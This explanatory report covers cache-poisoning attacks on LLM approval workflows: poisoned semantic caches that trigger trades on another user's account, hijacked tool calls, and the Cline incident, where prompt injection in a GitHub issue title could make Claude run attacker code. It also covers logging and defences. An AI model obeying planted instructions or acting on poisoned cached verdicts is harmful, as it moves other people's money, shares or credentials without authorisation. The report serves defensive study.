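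In the attacked run, the attacker first sent the agent a request about selling Stock A. The agent's reply contained a tool call to sell 5,000 shares, and GPTCache stored the reply. A second user then asked a harmless question about market news. The attacker had prepared the first request to match that question, so the cache returned the stored reply, and the software placed the sell order on the second user's account.

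The tool took only a stock, a quantity and a direction as inputs, so the account presumably came from the second user's session. That would explain how one customer's cached reply could trigger a trade of another customer's shares without the attacker needing access to that second account.

This was a single laboratory demonstration, and the paper reports no success rate for it. The demonstration shows that the attack can work if a cache shared between users stores tool calls and the software executes them without another check, but not how many real trading systems are built this way.

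### The tool-call experiment

The same paper measured a related attack on a larger set of tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests whether models choose the right tool. Each cache entry held a tool call and its result. The attacker tried to make ordinary tasks match an entry for a malicious command that reads a system file.

| | Semantic cache | Key-value states matched by meaning |
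|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of the attack | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Correct tool, normal use | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Correct tool, under attack | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Correct answer, normal use | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Correct answer, under attack | 3.2% | 7.9% |

The paper's text defines the attacked scores differently, as the share of cases in which the agent used the attacker's tool or gave the attacker's result. By that definition, 8.7% would mean the attack usually failed, which contradicts the 90.6% hit rate and the paper's conclusion. The table makes sense only if the scores measure how often the agent was still correct.

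A rough calculation supports this reading. With a hit rate of 90.6%, the model handles the other 9.4% of requests. If it picks the right tool for 93.2% of those, the overall score is 8.8%, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation predicts 8.2% for correct answers, well above the reported 3.2%, and the paper does not explain the gap.

In this experiment, a cache hit returned the stored result without running the tool again. The figures therefore measure how often the agent received the wrong tool call and answer, not the rate of unauthorised payments or trades. All the tasks used the same malicious command, so the results are weak evidence about other targets.

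### Errors that outlast the cache entry

Deleting a poisoned entry doesn't remove data that other software has already copied from it. For example, the payment workflow might record that the printing firm has a good payment history and include that note in the prompt for the firm's next invoice. The model could then approve a doubtful request partly because of the note, which is based on an approval the model never gave.

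*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example without an attacker. An agent mistakes a sarcastic remark in a meeting for a formal agreement and saves its summary to shared memory, where other agents treat the agreement as fact.

Notes can also lose the conditions attached to the original information. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on what they call authority collapse, in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In the same way, "Approved by the model for $480" could become "approved supplier".

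### When the reviewer uses the same cache

A company might add a second model call to check the first. If both calls send the same prompt through the same response cache, the second normally returns the first one's answer. The log then contains two matching verdicts, but the model ran at most once.

This can remove most of the benefit of a second review. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of bad payments. Two independent reviewers would both approve only 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). If the second repeats the first's answer, both still approve 5%. In practice, two calls to the same model would probably make some of the same mistakes even without a cache.

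Giving the reviewer different instructions prevents an exact match between the two steps, but it may not stop a supplier who plants an approval. The harmless invoice passes through both steps, so the cache may store an approval at each. The fraudulent invoice can then match both cached approvals. Using a different model for the reviewer helps only if the cache takes the model's name into account.

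In the computation caches, different instructions before a code file change the file's prefix keys, so a text collision prepared for the first reviewer would not work on a second reviewer with different instructions. But on a server with the old image flaw, the second reviewer could receive the same wrong picture whatever its instructions were.

None of these sources tested two reviewers with a shared cache, so these conclusions are inferences from how the caches work. A company can avoid the problem by turning off cache reuse for the second call.

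### A plausible record of a decision nobody made

Many logs would contain the text of the $4,800 request, the model's name, a time and the word "approve". An auditor reading this would probably conclude that the model had ignored the spending limit. The company might then rewrite its prompt or buy a better model, but neither would remove the cause.

Rerunning the request could add to the confusion. If the entry is still cached, the workflow gives the same wrong answer. If it has expired, the model may correctly answer "refer", which makes the first verdict look like a random error. A stored explanation might contain a clue, such as a reference to $480, but a general phrase like "complies with policy" would fit either invoice.

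*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human approvals. An entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of a document she approved, or under which policy.

Even the full text of a request may not show everything that influenced the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of 63 cases in which an agent had abandoned part of its work but the server had kept the computation for it. That saved computation changed a protected decision in 25 of the cases, although the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in long sessions, and less in prefix caches that match exact tokens.

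### What the log should contain

For a response cache, a few extra fields would make the false approval visible:

| Field | Example | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | Hit | The model did not assess this request |
| Stored entry | Entry 2107 | Which other decisions may be wrong |
| Origin of the entry | $480 request, 3 March, same supplier | What the model actually approved |
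| Similarity score and threshold | 0.97, with a minimum of 0.90 | The two requests were not identical |
| Model versions | The model that wrote the answer, and the embedding model | Whether either has changed since |
| Policy versions | Version 3 when stored, version 4 when reused | The rules changed in between |

The log also needs its own copy of the cached request and answer, because caches often delete entries quickly and the evidence may be gone before anyone notices a bad payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that without a record of where information came from, an audit can inspect only the information's current value, not how it led to a past action.

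Common logging tools cover part of this list. The *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* for LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, includes fields for whether a request hit the cache, the request, the response and, optionally, the cache key. Another optional field can identify the version of the prompt template, which would capture the policy version if the rules are in the template. The specification has no standard field for the similarity score or the request that created the cache entry. The model field holds the name sent in the request, which after a cache hit may not be the model that wrote the answer.

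OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a count of the input tokens that a provider read from its cache. An approval workflow reuses its standard opening on nearly every request, so cached tokens are normal and the count can't reveal a collision. The attributes for a model call don't cover response-cache hits, stored entries or similarity scores, and recording the messages is optional.

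Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend flagging any cache hit where the customer, session or model differs from the one recorded with the stored entry. This check would have caught the trading attack if the log identified each customer. It might miss the fraudulent supplier, because the payment workflow uses one company credential for everyone. Recording which supplier filled in each form would at least let an investigator group the requests by supplier.

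Shah and Kathrotia tested how much fuller records help. They ran 240 multi-step agent tasks, half of them with a deliberate fault, and checked how often each type of log identified the exact step that caused the problem:

| Log | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style records | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Full records without links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
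| Full records without approval and cache identifiers | 65.0% |

The full records performed so well partly because the researchers designed them to capture the kinds of fault they then introduced. Those faults included computation left over on the server, but not a poisoned response cache. The test still gives a useful idea of the time and storage the records need. Records averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond each to write. At ten records per payment, a million payments would need about 5 gigabytes, not counting the stored requests and images.

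Protecting the audit log from changes is a separate problem from keeping wrong approvals out of it. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that saves a signed record of each proposal and verdict before an action can take effect. An auditor can later recompute the verdicts of the system's checks, and a test verified 100 million events in 254.5 seconds. But a signature would only prove that nobody had altered the record, so if the cache supplied a wrong approval before the system signed it, the log would preserve that approval.

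### Finding every affected decision

With good records, an investigator can start from one bad payment and work outwards:

1. Read the identifier of the stored entry in the payment's record, and save a copy of the entry before removing it.
2. Find the request that created the entry, who sent it, and what else that person submitted.
3. Search the log for every other decision that reused the entry.
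4. Check whether the cache stored any of those reused answers again as new entries. If so, search for those too.
5. Rerun each affected request with all caches off, using the rules that applied at the time.
6. Follow the wrong approvals to the payments, notes and messages that they produced.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose the March approval answered 40 later requests, and the cache saved three of those answers as new entries, which answered 12 more. A search for the original entry would find the 40 decisions but miss the other 12. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a system that avoids this by writing a new record for every reuse, with a pointer back to the original decision.

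Most of the affected payments may be legitimate, since an old approval is often right for a similar invoice. The rerun can only sort them, because a model can give different answers to the same request and the original model version may no longer be available. An employee should check any payment that now gets "refer", and perhaps all the large ones.

The investigator also needs to know when the entry stopped causing harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest measuring invalidation lag, the time between a correction and the removal of the outdated item. If an operator corrected a rule at noon but the old approval stayed in the cache until 3 p.m., the investigator has to include those three hours in the search.

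Prefix and image collisions are harder to trace, because ordinary logs don't identify the stored computation that the model used. If the company kept the original files and prompts, an investigator could recompute their old cache keys and look for different inputs with the same key. This should work for vLLM 0.6.4 on Python 3.12, whose keys were predictable. It would also work for the old image flaw, if the archive holds the original files rather than converted copies. If the server used a random seed that nobody saved, the remaining option is to rerun every decision made while the vulnerable software was in use.

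### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, describes the Annex I systems as those embedded in products.

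Many approval workflows probably fall outside it. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education as examples of Annex III uses. A model that screens job applicants could be covered, while one that only checks suppliers' invoices or code changes probably would not.

Article 12 doesn't mention caches. Its only detailed list of required fields applies to remote biometric identification, and covers the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, there is a good argument that a reused verdict counts as a relevant event, since nobody could trace a wrong decision without knowing that the verdict was reused. But the article doesn't explicitly require systems to log a similarity score or the origin of a stored answer.

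A company could also follow common advice and still miss the problem. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends an inference log, which records each run of the model, for finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A response-cache hit never reaches the model server, so a log kept there would have no entry for the decision. The gateway would have to record it, but if the company added the gateway itself, the AI system's supplier may not know it exists.

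## Which workflows are most exposed

Three things have to happen before a poisoned cache does any damage. The cache must store a harmful item, a later request must match it, and the workflow must act on the result before anyone steps in:

P(damage) = P(stored) × P(matched | stored) × P(acted on | matched)

If any one of these is close to zero, the workflow is fairly safe even when the other two are high. Suppose a supplier can always get an honest approval into the cache, and a fraudulent request then matches it 80% of the time. With no later check, the fraud succeeds 80% of the time. If an employee reviews every payment and catches nine frauds in ten, the figure drops to 8%.

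### What raises the risk

The chance that an attacker can poison the cache is high when outsiders write part of the input, because they can influence what the cache stores. The risk also depends on the kind of item stored. A stored verdict or plan takes effect as soon as a request matches it. Stored computation helps an attacker only if two different inputs get the same cache key, and vLLM's current default settings make such collisions impractical.

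Templates make a match more likely if the cache embeds the whole prompt. A shared cache also helps the attacker, because it can answer one person's request with another person's entry. Operators have good reason to share caches, since Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that semantic caches save money mainly by reusing answers between users, as one user rarely sends similar queries repeatedly. Approval workflows are partly an exception, because the same supplier may send a nearly identical invoice every month.

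The third probability depends on what happens after the verdict. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that planted text must be persuasive to deceive a person. It doesn't need to be persuasive if a few lines of code check it for the word "approve".

A later check that doesn't depend on the same cache lowers the risk, such as human review, a fixed rule like a payment limit, or a second model call with caching turned off. The size of the loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A moderator can delete a post within minutes, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover by the next morning.

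### Six kinds of workflow

The table applies these conditions to six kinds of decision. It leaves out whether the cache is shared and whether it stores verdicts, because those depend on how each company sets up its software, which is unknown for most real systems. The four middle columns are inferences about typical arrangements. In the last column, "demonstrated" means researchers carried out an attack in a laboratory, and "illustrated" means they described one without running it.

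| Workflow | What outsiders write | How alike the requests are | Result of a wrong approval | Likely later check | Evidence of cache poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment approval | Form details, invoice | Very | Money leaves, often for good | Payment limits, bookkeeping | Illustrated |
| Compliance review | Contracts, customer details | Fairly | A forbidden deal goes ahead | A lawyer, in large cases | Illustrated |
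| Code audit | The whole file | Same instructions, varied code | Harmful code enters a product | Tests, human reviewers | Demonstrated |
| Content moderation | The whole post | Same instructions, varied posts | A forbidden post appears | Complaints from users | Demonstrated |
| Trading agent | Other users' questions, news | Less | Shares change hands | Trading limits | Demonstrated |
| Insurance or expense claims | Form details, receipts, photographs | Very | Money leaves | Spot checks | Inferred |

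Payments and insurance claims meet the conditions best, yet researchers have tested them least. Wu, Ying and colleagues sketch a payment prompt in which the model reviews a transaction's compliance, so it also illustrates compliance review. They also name legal-compliance systems that retrieve documents as a possible target for semantic poisoning. Such a system might paste the same regulation into hundreds of prompts, which would make the cache treat unrelated cases as similar.

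Insurance claims resemble payments, except that the claimants are strangers and often send photographs, so the image cache is also a risk. Expense claims are less worrying because the claimant is a known employee, the sums are usually small, and the company may be able to recover the money later.

For code audit, a semantic cache might now be a bigger problem than prefix collisions, even with no attacker involved. Programmers often resubmit a file after changing a few lines, which may barely move the embedding of a long file. The cache could then return the earlier "no problems found" for a change that introduced a problem. None of the experiments described above appears to have tested this, and a sensible operator would not use a semantic cache for code audit.

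A large site can't have an employee check every post, but one wrong approval in content moderation usually does less harm than one in a payment workflow. An exact-match cache also suits moderation well, since the same picture posted twice normally deserves the same verdict.

The trading demonstration had the most alarming outcome, but trading systems that reuse cached LLM answers may be rare. Good trading advice depends on prices and news from the last few minutes, so an operator who understands this has little reason to reuse old answers.

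The most exposed workflow is probably one that pays suppliers or claimants automatically, stores verdicts in a semantic cache, and has no fixed rule that checks the amount afterwards. This ranking is based on the conditions for an attack and could change if someone tested a real approval form. A payment workflow with no response cache and an up-to-date inference server may well be safer than a carelessly built moderation system.

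### How much authority models have

Companies can now buy ready-made decision steps. OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, according to its *Changelog*. The API turns text and images into answers in a set format that other software can use directly. One request can contain up to 400 questions, and customers can cache input that several requests share. A company could use it to ask a model a long list of policy questions about every invoice.

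On 30 October OpenAI introduced automatic review for software agents. In eligible projects that turn it on, a model considers the intent of the conversation and the risk, then approves or denies an agent's requests to use certain tools or gain permissions. This is an approval workflow because the model's verdict determines whether the agent may act. It covers only supported types of request.

The evidence for content moderation is thinner. *Shipping smarter agents with every new model* (2025), a promotional summary, describes how SafetyKit uses OpenAI's models to enforce policies for marketplaces and payment platforms. It advertises that SafetyKit can review all of a platform's user content, but doesn't establish how often platforms act on a verdict without asking a person. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe moderation by models that can read images as widely adopted. They say, plausibly, that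 this is because an operator only has to write an instruction in plain language, whereas older methods required training a separate model for each kind of forbidden image.

These sources confirm that the products exist, but they are weak evidence of how many payments, claims or code changes a model approves alone. They also contain little about what customers store. For the Decisions API, OpenAI lists encrypted key-value states that expire within 24 hours and abuse-detection logs that it normally keeps for up to 30 days. It lists no store of earlier answers for reuse. But a customer could cache answers in its own gateway in front of the service, and that cache would not appear in OpenAI's terms.

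### What hosted services store

A company that uses a hosted model depends on the provider's prefix caching, which the major providers call prompt caching. OpenAI turns it on by default. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, customers of its main API must enable caching, while its managed agents always use it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, caching is on by default for supported Gemini models, and an administrator can turn it off for a whole project. Microsoft offers prompt caching for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure.

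| Provider | What the cache stores | How long | Who can share an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Key-value states | Up to 24 hours | One organisation |
| Anthropic | Key-value states and cryptographic hashes | 5 minutes by default, or 1 hour | One workspace, or one organisation on some platforms |
| Google Cloud | Inputs, outputs and data derived from them | Up to 24 hours | One project |
| Microsoft | Key-value states | Up to 24 hours | One subscription |

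Google's entry stands out because it includes outputs, but Google Cloud doesn't describe returning an old answer to a new request. The model's earlier answers in a conversation become part of the next prompt, and that alone would be a reason to keep them. When memory runs out, Google moves only key-value states to longer-term storage.

All four providers keep their customers' caches separate, so a stranger with another account should not be able to poison a company's approvals. The boundaries inside a company vary more. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. If a company gave payment approvals their own workspace, an employee experimenting in a different one could not reach the same cache entries. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the boundary is the whole organisation, so that employee could share a cache with the payment workflow.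 OpenAI lets a customer separate groups of requests with an optional key. It presents this mainly as a way to keep accounts for different users, and as protection against someone probing the cache to learn what others have sent.

A shared cache is dangerous only if a prompt can match the wrong entry. Anthropic requires prompt segments to be identical, including images, and mentions cryptographic hashes, which is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't name the hash function. OpenAI says it hashes the start of a prompt to choose a machine, but doesn't name the function either. The collision experiments did not cover either service.

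OpenAI's minimum prompt length for caching reduces exposure, more or less by accident. On its newer models, the cache stores nothing from prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the model would process all of the 1,000-token payment prompt described earlier every time.

Exposure also depends on where the cached part ends. OpenAI gives the example of a model that judges whether customers were satisfied with a chatbot. The developer puts the grading rules first and marks their end as the end of the cached part, so the conversation being judged never enters the cache. OpenAI recommends this layout to save money, and reports that about 70% of the input tokens came from the cache in one deployment. The layout also improves security. If only the company's own instructions are cached, a supplier's text can neither be stored nor match anything, a protection that the automatic mode doesn't offer.

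Hosted caches are harder to clean up. OpenAI offers no way to clear entries by hand, so a customer who suspects a problem has to either wait for them to expire or change the prompt so that it no longer matches. Google lets customers turn caching off.

### Self-run servers and gateways

A company that runs its own model has more control but also more ways to make a mistake. It chooses the version of the inference server, the hash function and any salt, and it can usually clear the cache by restarting the server. It also has to install patches itself, and a server that isn't updated remains vulnerable to the flaws they fix.

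Hosted and self-run systems are less distinct than they seem, because large providers use much of the same software. Wu, Ying and colleagues list DeepSeek as a user of vLLM, xAI and Microsoft Azure as users of SGLang, and ByteDance as a user of AIBrix. This doesn't prove that any of those companies' services were vulnerable, since a provider may change the code or choose safer settings, but customers can't easily check whether it has.

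The response cache is the larger concern in both cases, and it usually comes from a gateway rather than the model provider. Wu, Ying and colleagues list Azure, AWS, Alibaba, Google and the gateway company Portkey among the firms that offer or recommend semantic caching. The cloud companies provide it as a feature that customers can deploy in their own services, so requests to a model on Azure don't necessarily go through a semantic cache.

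Microsoft publishes a sample configuration that customers might copy. It stores answers for 60 seconds, keeps a separate cache for each subscription, and limits calls to ten a minute. The limit would seriously slow someone who has to test thousands of candidate texts, but it would not stop a supplier who needs only two requests. The separate caches would not stop that supplier either if all suppliers' requests went through one subscription.

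A hosted model with no response cache is probably the safest of the common arrangements, if the provider's matching is sound. Adding a semantic cache removes most of that advantage.

### The Cline incident

Researchers ran all the response-cache and prefix-cache attacks described above on their own systems. A real attack would leave few traces in common logs, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that nobody had tried one.

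An incident in February 2026 involved both a language model and a poisoned cache, though the cache held software instead of a model's work. Cline makes an AI coding tool and develops it publicly on GitHub. In December 2025 it began using the model Claude to sort the problem reports that people submit there. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it.

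According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could hide instructions in the title of a report and trick the model into running the attacker's code. The model had no permission to change Cline's source code, but its job shared a build cache with the job that published a new version of the software every night. An attacker could replace entries in that cache to run code inside the publishing job and steal the credentials for releasing Cline's products.

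The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. As Khan recounts in *Clinejection* (2026), Cline did not answer several messages, and Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool.

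On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of that tool. It also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours, and Cline found no malicious code in it.

Cline confirms the flaw and the misuse of the credential, but the link between them is less certain. Khan found odd failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that someone had poisoned the build cache. Khan calls the model the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

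A build cache works differently from the caches in an approval workflow. It stores files, such as the code libraries a program needs, so that the build job doesn't have to download them again. The job then runs those files. The cache doesn't use a similarity score, and the attacker doesn't need a hash collision, because they store the wrong files under the right key. In Cline's nightly job, the key came from a hash of the list of required libraries, so a matching key didn't guarantee that the entry contained the right files. The attacker also has to run code on the company's systems first, whereas someone poisoning a semantic cache only sends ordinary requests.

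The incident is still relevant to approval workflows. The model's official permissions were modest. It could read the code and respond to reports, and only the shared cache connected it to the release of a product with millions of users. A company that lists its models' official permissions could miss a connection like that.

The other similarity is that a job open to strangers could write to a cache that a trusted job read. The same thing could happen if a company ran its public chatbot and its payment approvals through one gateway with a shared semantic cache. Their prompts would normally be too different to match. But if the cache compared only the last message, a chatbot visitor might be able to plant an answer that the payment workflow later treats as a verdict.

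## Checks on cache hits and separation of users

An operator who keeps a semantic cache can check each match before reusing an answer, and can store different users' entries separately. Several research groups published checks in 2026, and the best blocked at least 82% of planted entries in three classes of attack while adding less than a millisecond. Most of these checks look for signs that an attacker has tricked the model into a wrong answer. A supplier who submits an honest small invoice to get an approval into the cache leaves no such signs, so the published results probably overstate how well the checks protect approvals.

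A check's block rate is the share of planted entries it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of good hits it rejects. A check could block every attack by rejecting every hit, so the block rate means little without the false-positive rate.

### Stricter matching

The simplest defence is a higher similarity threshold. It works well against attacks that start from unrelated text, which often only just reach the threshold, but works badly when the planted request contains the victim's question or a close rewording of it. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the threshold until it rejected 5% of good hits, it stopped only about a quarter of the fluent planted requests.

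A better embedding model may separate requests that a cheaper one does not. Wu, Ying and colleagues repeated their customer-service attack with three of OpenAI's embedding models. The largest, text-embedding-3-large, let fewer planted entries through when the cache held few of them, but this advantage shrank as the attacker added more. It also cost 6.5 times as much as the small version.

Other defences compare embeddings differently. An operator can require several embedding models to agree on a match, since text that causes a false match in one may not do so in another. Afiffy and colleagues, in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, proposed grouping cached requests into clusters and matching new requests against the cluster centres. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that such methods are still unreliable when valid and invalid hits have very similar embeddings, but they did not measure a block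 rate for clustering.

**Secret salts** make the cache's embeddings harder to predict. The operator adds the same short, secret random string to every request before computing the embedding. An attacker who prepares a match on a private copy of the embedding model then works with embeddings that differ slightly from the cache's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a random string of five tokens against their own attack. The string lowered the hit rate by 19 percentage points when placed at the start of the request and by fewer than 10 when placed at the end. They describe salting as a lightweight mitigation, not a complete defence.

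Salting would do little to protect the payment workflow. The cache adds the same string to the $480 request and the $4,800 request, so the two texts remain nearly identical.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

Attack text that a search program has assembled often reads strangely. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

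where P is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest computing this once, before the cache stores a request, and refusing to store anything with an unusually high score. That adds no delay to later lookups.

Attackers can get around the filter by writing normal sentences, or by making their search program prefer plausible words. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on their own planted requests and reported its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious requests that the filter flags):

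F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter caught nearly every attack, but its precision averaged 0.22, meaning almost four in five of the requests it flagged were harmless. Its F1 score was 0.37, compared with 0.53 for rewording each request before use and 0.50 for a vote among three programs trained to recognise prompt injection. These two alternatives worked very well against planted requests that told the model to disregard the question, but much worse against those in ordinary language.

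Wu, Wang and colleagues' own detector instead compares the new request with the stored answer. It computes the perplexity of the answer given the request, so "Mount Fuji" gets a high score after a question about the world's highest mountain. This raised the F1 score to 0.87 in a test on 100 user queries. They acknowledge that the detector is weaker on open-ended questions. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an advertisement for an obscure brand reads like a normal answer.

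Other groups got worse results from the same idea. *LaCache* tested it against a tuned prompt-injection attack, and the share of planted answers that matched the victim's question fell only from 95% to 72%. The attackers in that test had more freedom to optimise their text, which may explain part of the difference.

This detector is weak at checking verdicts because "approve" is a natural reply to any approval prompt, so a small language model would probably assign it a high probability whatever the amount. A model good enough to assign "approve" a low probability after a $4,800 request could make the decision itself with about the same compute, because the verdict is only a word long.

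### A second model as judge

The operator can have a language model check whether the stored entry suits the new request, instead of computing a score. Wu, Ying and colleagues added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a filter after each cache hit. In their customer-service test, the attack's average hit rate fell from 66% to 27%. They estimate that the filter delays the start of an answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds. Their code for the filter, which GPTCache has accepted, lets the operator choose the model and write its instructions.

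A larger judge did better but took longer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-v4-flash to compare the stored and new requests ten times and counted how often it answered "unsafe". This check blocked about 70% of the planted entries in the two harder classes of attack and took 4.4 seconds per cache hit. Repeating the comparison ten times probably accounts for much of that delay.

The judge performed worse when it was shown the stored answer. It flagged 30.1% of the genuine entries in all ten votes, so no setting could keep false positives down to 5%, and its block rate at that limit was zero. An operator would discover this only by testing the judge on genuine traffic, and might well assume until then that more information improves its decisions.

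A judge is also less worthwhile for approvals than for long answers. Caching an essay avoids generating hundreds of words, which takes more computation than a short check. A verdict is short, so caching it mostly avoids reading the invoice and the rules, and a judge that compares two invoices under those rules has to read at least as much.

### *LaCache*: comparing the start of a fresh answer

*LaCache*, published in August 2026, exploits the attacker's limited control over the model's reply. Attackers can write any request they like, but they cannot choose what the model would say to the victim. The cache works as follows:

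1. It looks for a stored request similar to the new one, as an ordinary semantic cache does.
2. If it finds one, the model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new request.
3. The cache compares the embedding of those tokens with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens.
4. If they are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh one, and the cache stores it.

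The paper proves that this catches attacks under two assumptions. Let x be the victim's request and x* the planted one. Let f(x) be the model's full answer to x, fₖ(x) the first k tokens of that answer, and d the distance between two embeddings. C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, and L is the length of the shorter answer in tokens.

**Semantic separability** requires the planted answer to differ substantially from the right one:

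d(f(x*), f(x)) > δ₂ / C

**Prefix coherency** requires the openings of two answers to reflect the difference between the whole answers:

d(fₖ(x*), fₖ(x)) > ε^(L − k) × d(f(x*), f(x))

Here δ₂ is the distance beyond which two embeddings share a key with a probability below p₂, as in the paper's definition of a semantic key. The theorem states that if both assumptions hold and k > L − ⌊log_ε C⌋, the cache detects the attack with a probability of at least 1 − p₂. The proof is short:

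1. The condition on k makes ε^(L − k) larger than C.
2. The two openings are therefore more than C × δ₂ / C = δ₂ apart.
3. Openings that far apart have different keys with a probability above 1 − p₂.

The result holds however cleverly the attacker writes the planted request, because its assumptions concern only the answers. But it depends mostly on the first assumption. The theorem guarantees that the cache will notice a wrong answer that is very different from the right one, but not one that resembles it. *LaCache* acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation.

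In the paper's own tests, among planted requests that had produced the attacker's answer, the method cut the share that could still reach the victim from 80% to zero for the attack from unrelated text, and from 95% to 1% for the prompt-injection attack. It was least effective when the planted request supplied false background text, with 14% still getting through. The cache kept 93% of its good hits.

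The researchers also tried to defeat it. An attacker who optimised for both comparisons at once succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts with the prompt-injection attack, and in none with the other. A simpler trick succeeded in up to 17% of attempts. The planted request asked for the correct answer first and the false statement afterwards, so that the first 20 tokens were genuine. In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the reader would have received the complete right answer before the false one, which the researchers count as a poor result for the attacker. But a program that searches a reply for a keyword might not detect the contradiction.

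### Short verdicts

Nobody appears to have tested *LaCache* on approvals, but two factual examples in the paper suggest a problem. For a question about the capital of Australia, a false answer naming Sydney had a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine answer. A false boiling point for water, 80 degrees Celsius, scored 0.827. With the models used in these examples, the cache accepts any score of 0.70 or higher, so both false answers would pass. The two requests in each pair were also similar enough to match.

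By the same reasoning, "The payment is approved" and "The payment is not approved" would probably pass as similar, though this would depend on the exact wording. Raising the limit to 0.83 would catch the two factual errors, but it would also reject far more good hits, since a tenth of the genuine rewordings scored below 0.734.

An operator could instead compare the verdicts letter by letter, which would be safe because it would always distinguish "approve" from "refer". But a verdict is usually shorter than 20 tokens, so the model would have generated the entire decision before the cache could determine whether to reuse the old one, and no computing time would be saved. In the paper's estimates for answers of 32 tokens and a hit rate of 10%, *LaCache* used slightly more computing time per request than a system with no cache (22.7 milliseconds compared with 22.3).

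Many approval prompts ask for a longer reply that includes a rationale. If the rationale comes before the verdict, the first 20 tokens might only restate that the printing firm has sent an invoice for leaflets. Those tokens would be the same for $480 and $4,800, so the cache would never compare the verdicts. Asking the model to put its verdict first would avoid this.

### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

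The most effective check in direct comparisons comes from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (September 2026). They describe a planted request as a rewording of the victim's question plus extra content that produces the wrong answer, so deleting the extra content should make the request more similar to the victim's question. Deleting part of an honest rewording usually makes it less similar.

For a stored request k and a new request q, the cache tries a set D(k) of shortened versions of k and measures the largest improvement:

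Deletion Gain = max over s in D(k) of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

The start of the extra content is unknown, so the cache cuts the request into pieces in two ways, normally four equal parts and two-word segments, and tries every unbroken run of pieces. It doesn't have to find the exact boundary. If some shortened version lies within a distance ε of the pure rewording, and the pure rewording scores γ higher than the full request, then Deletion Gain is at least γ − ε, because moving an embedding of length 1 by a distance ε changes its cosine with another by at most ε.

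Deleting a harmless phrase like "Please tell me" also improves the match, so Deletion Gain alone rejects many good hits. The Answer Check therefore tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. Let s* be the best shortened version, d* the deleted text, y the stored answer, and W the set of meaningful words in a text:

Answer deletion loss = cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s*), E(y))

Echo = number of words in both W(d*) and W(y) but not in W(q)

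The cache rejects a hit if Deletion Gain exceeds its threshold and either the answer deletion loss exceeds its own threshold or Echo is at least 1. The paper's examples include the question about Samuel Blackwell's death, to which the attacker had added the year 1945, and a harmless question about the longest English word.

| | Planted "1945" | Harmless "Please tell me" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity after the best deletion | 0.99594 | 0.98608 |
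| Similarity of the full stored request | 0.97411 | 0.93854 |
| Deletion Gain | 0.02183 | 0.04754 |
| Threshold for Deletion Gain | 0.00265 | 0.00016 |
| Answer deletion loss | 0.01605 | −0.02364 |
| Threshold for the loss | 0.01966 | 0.01738 |
| Echo | 1 | 0 |
| Result | Reject | Reuse |

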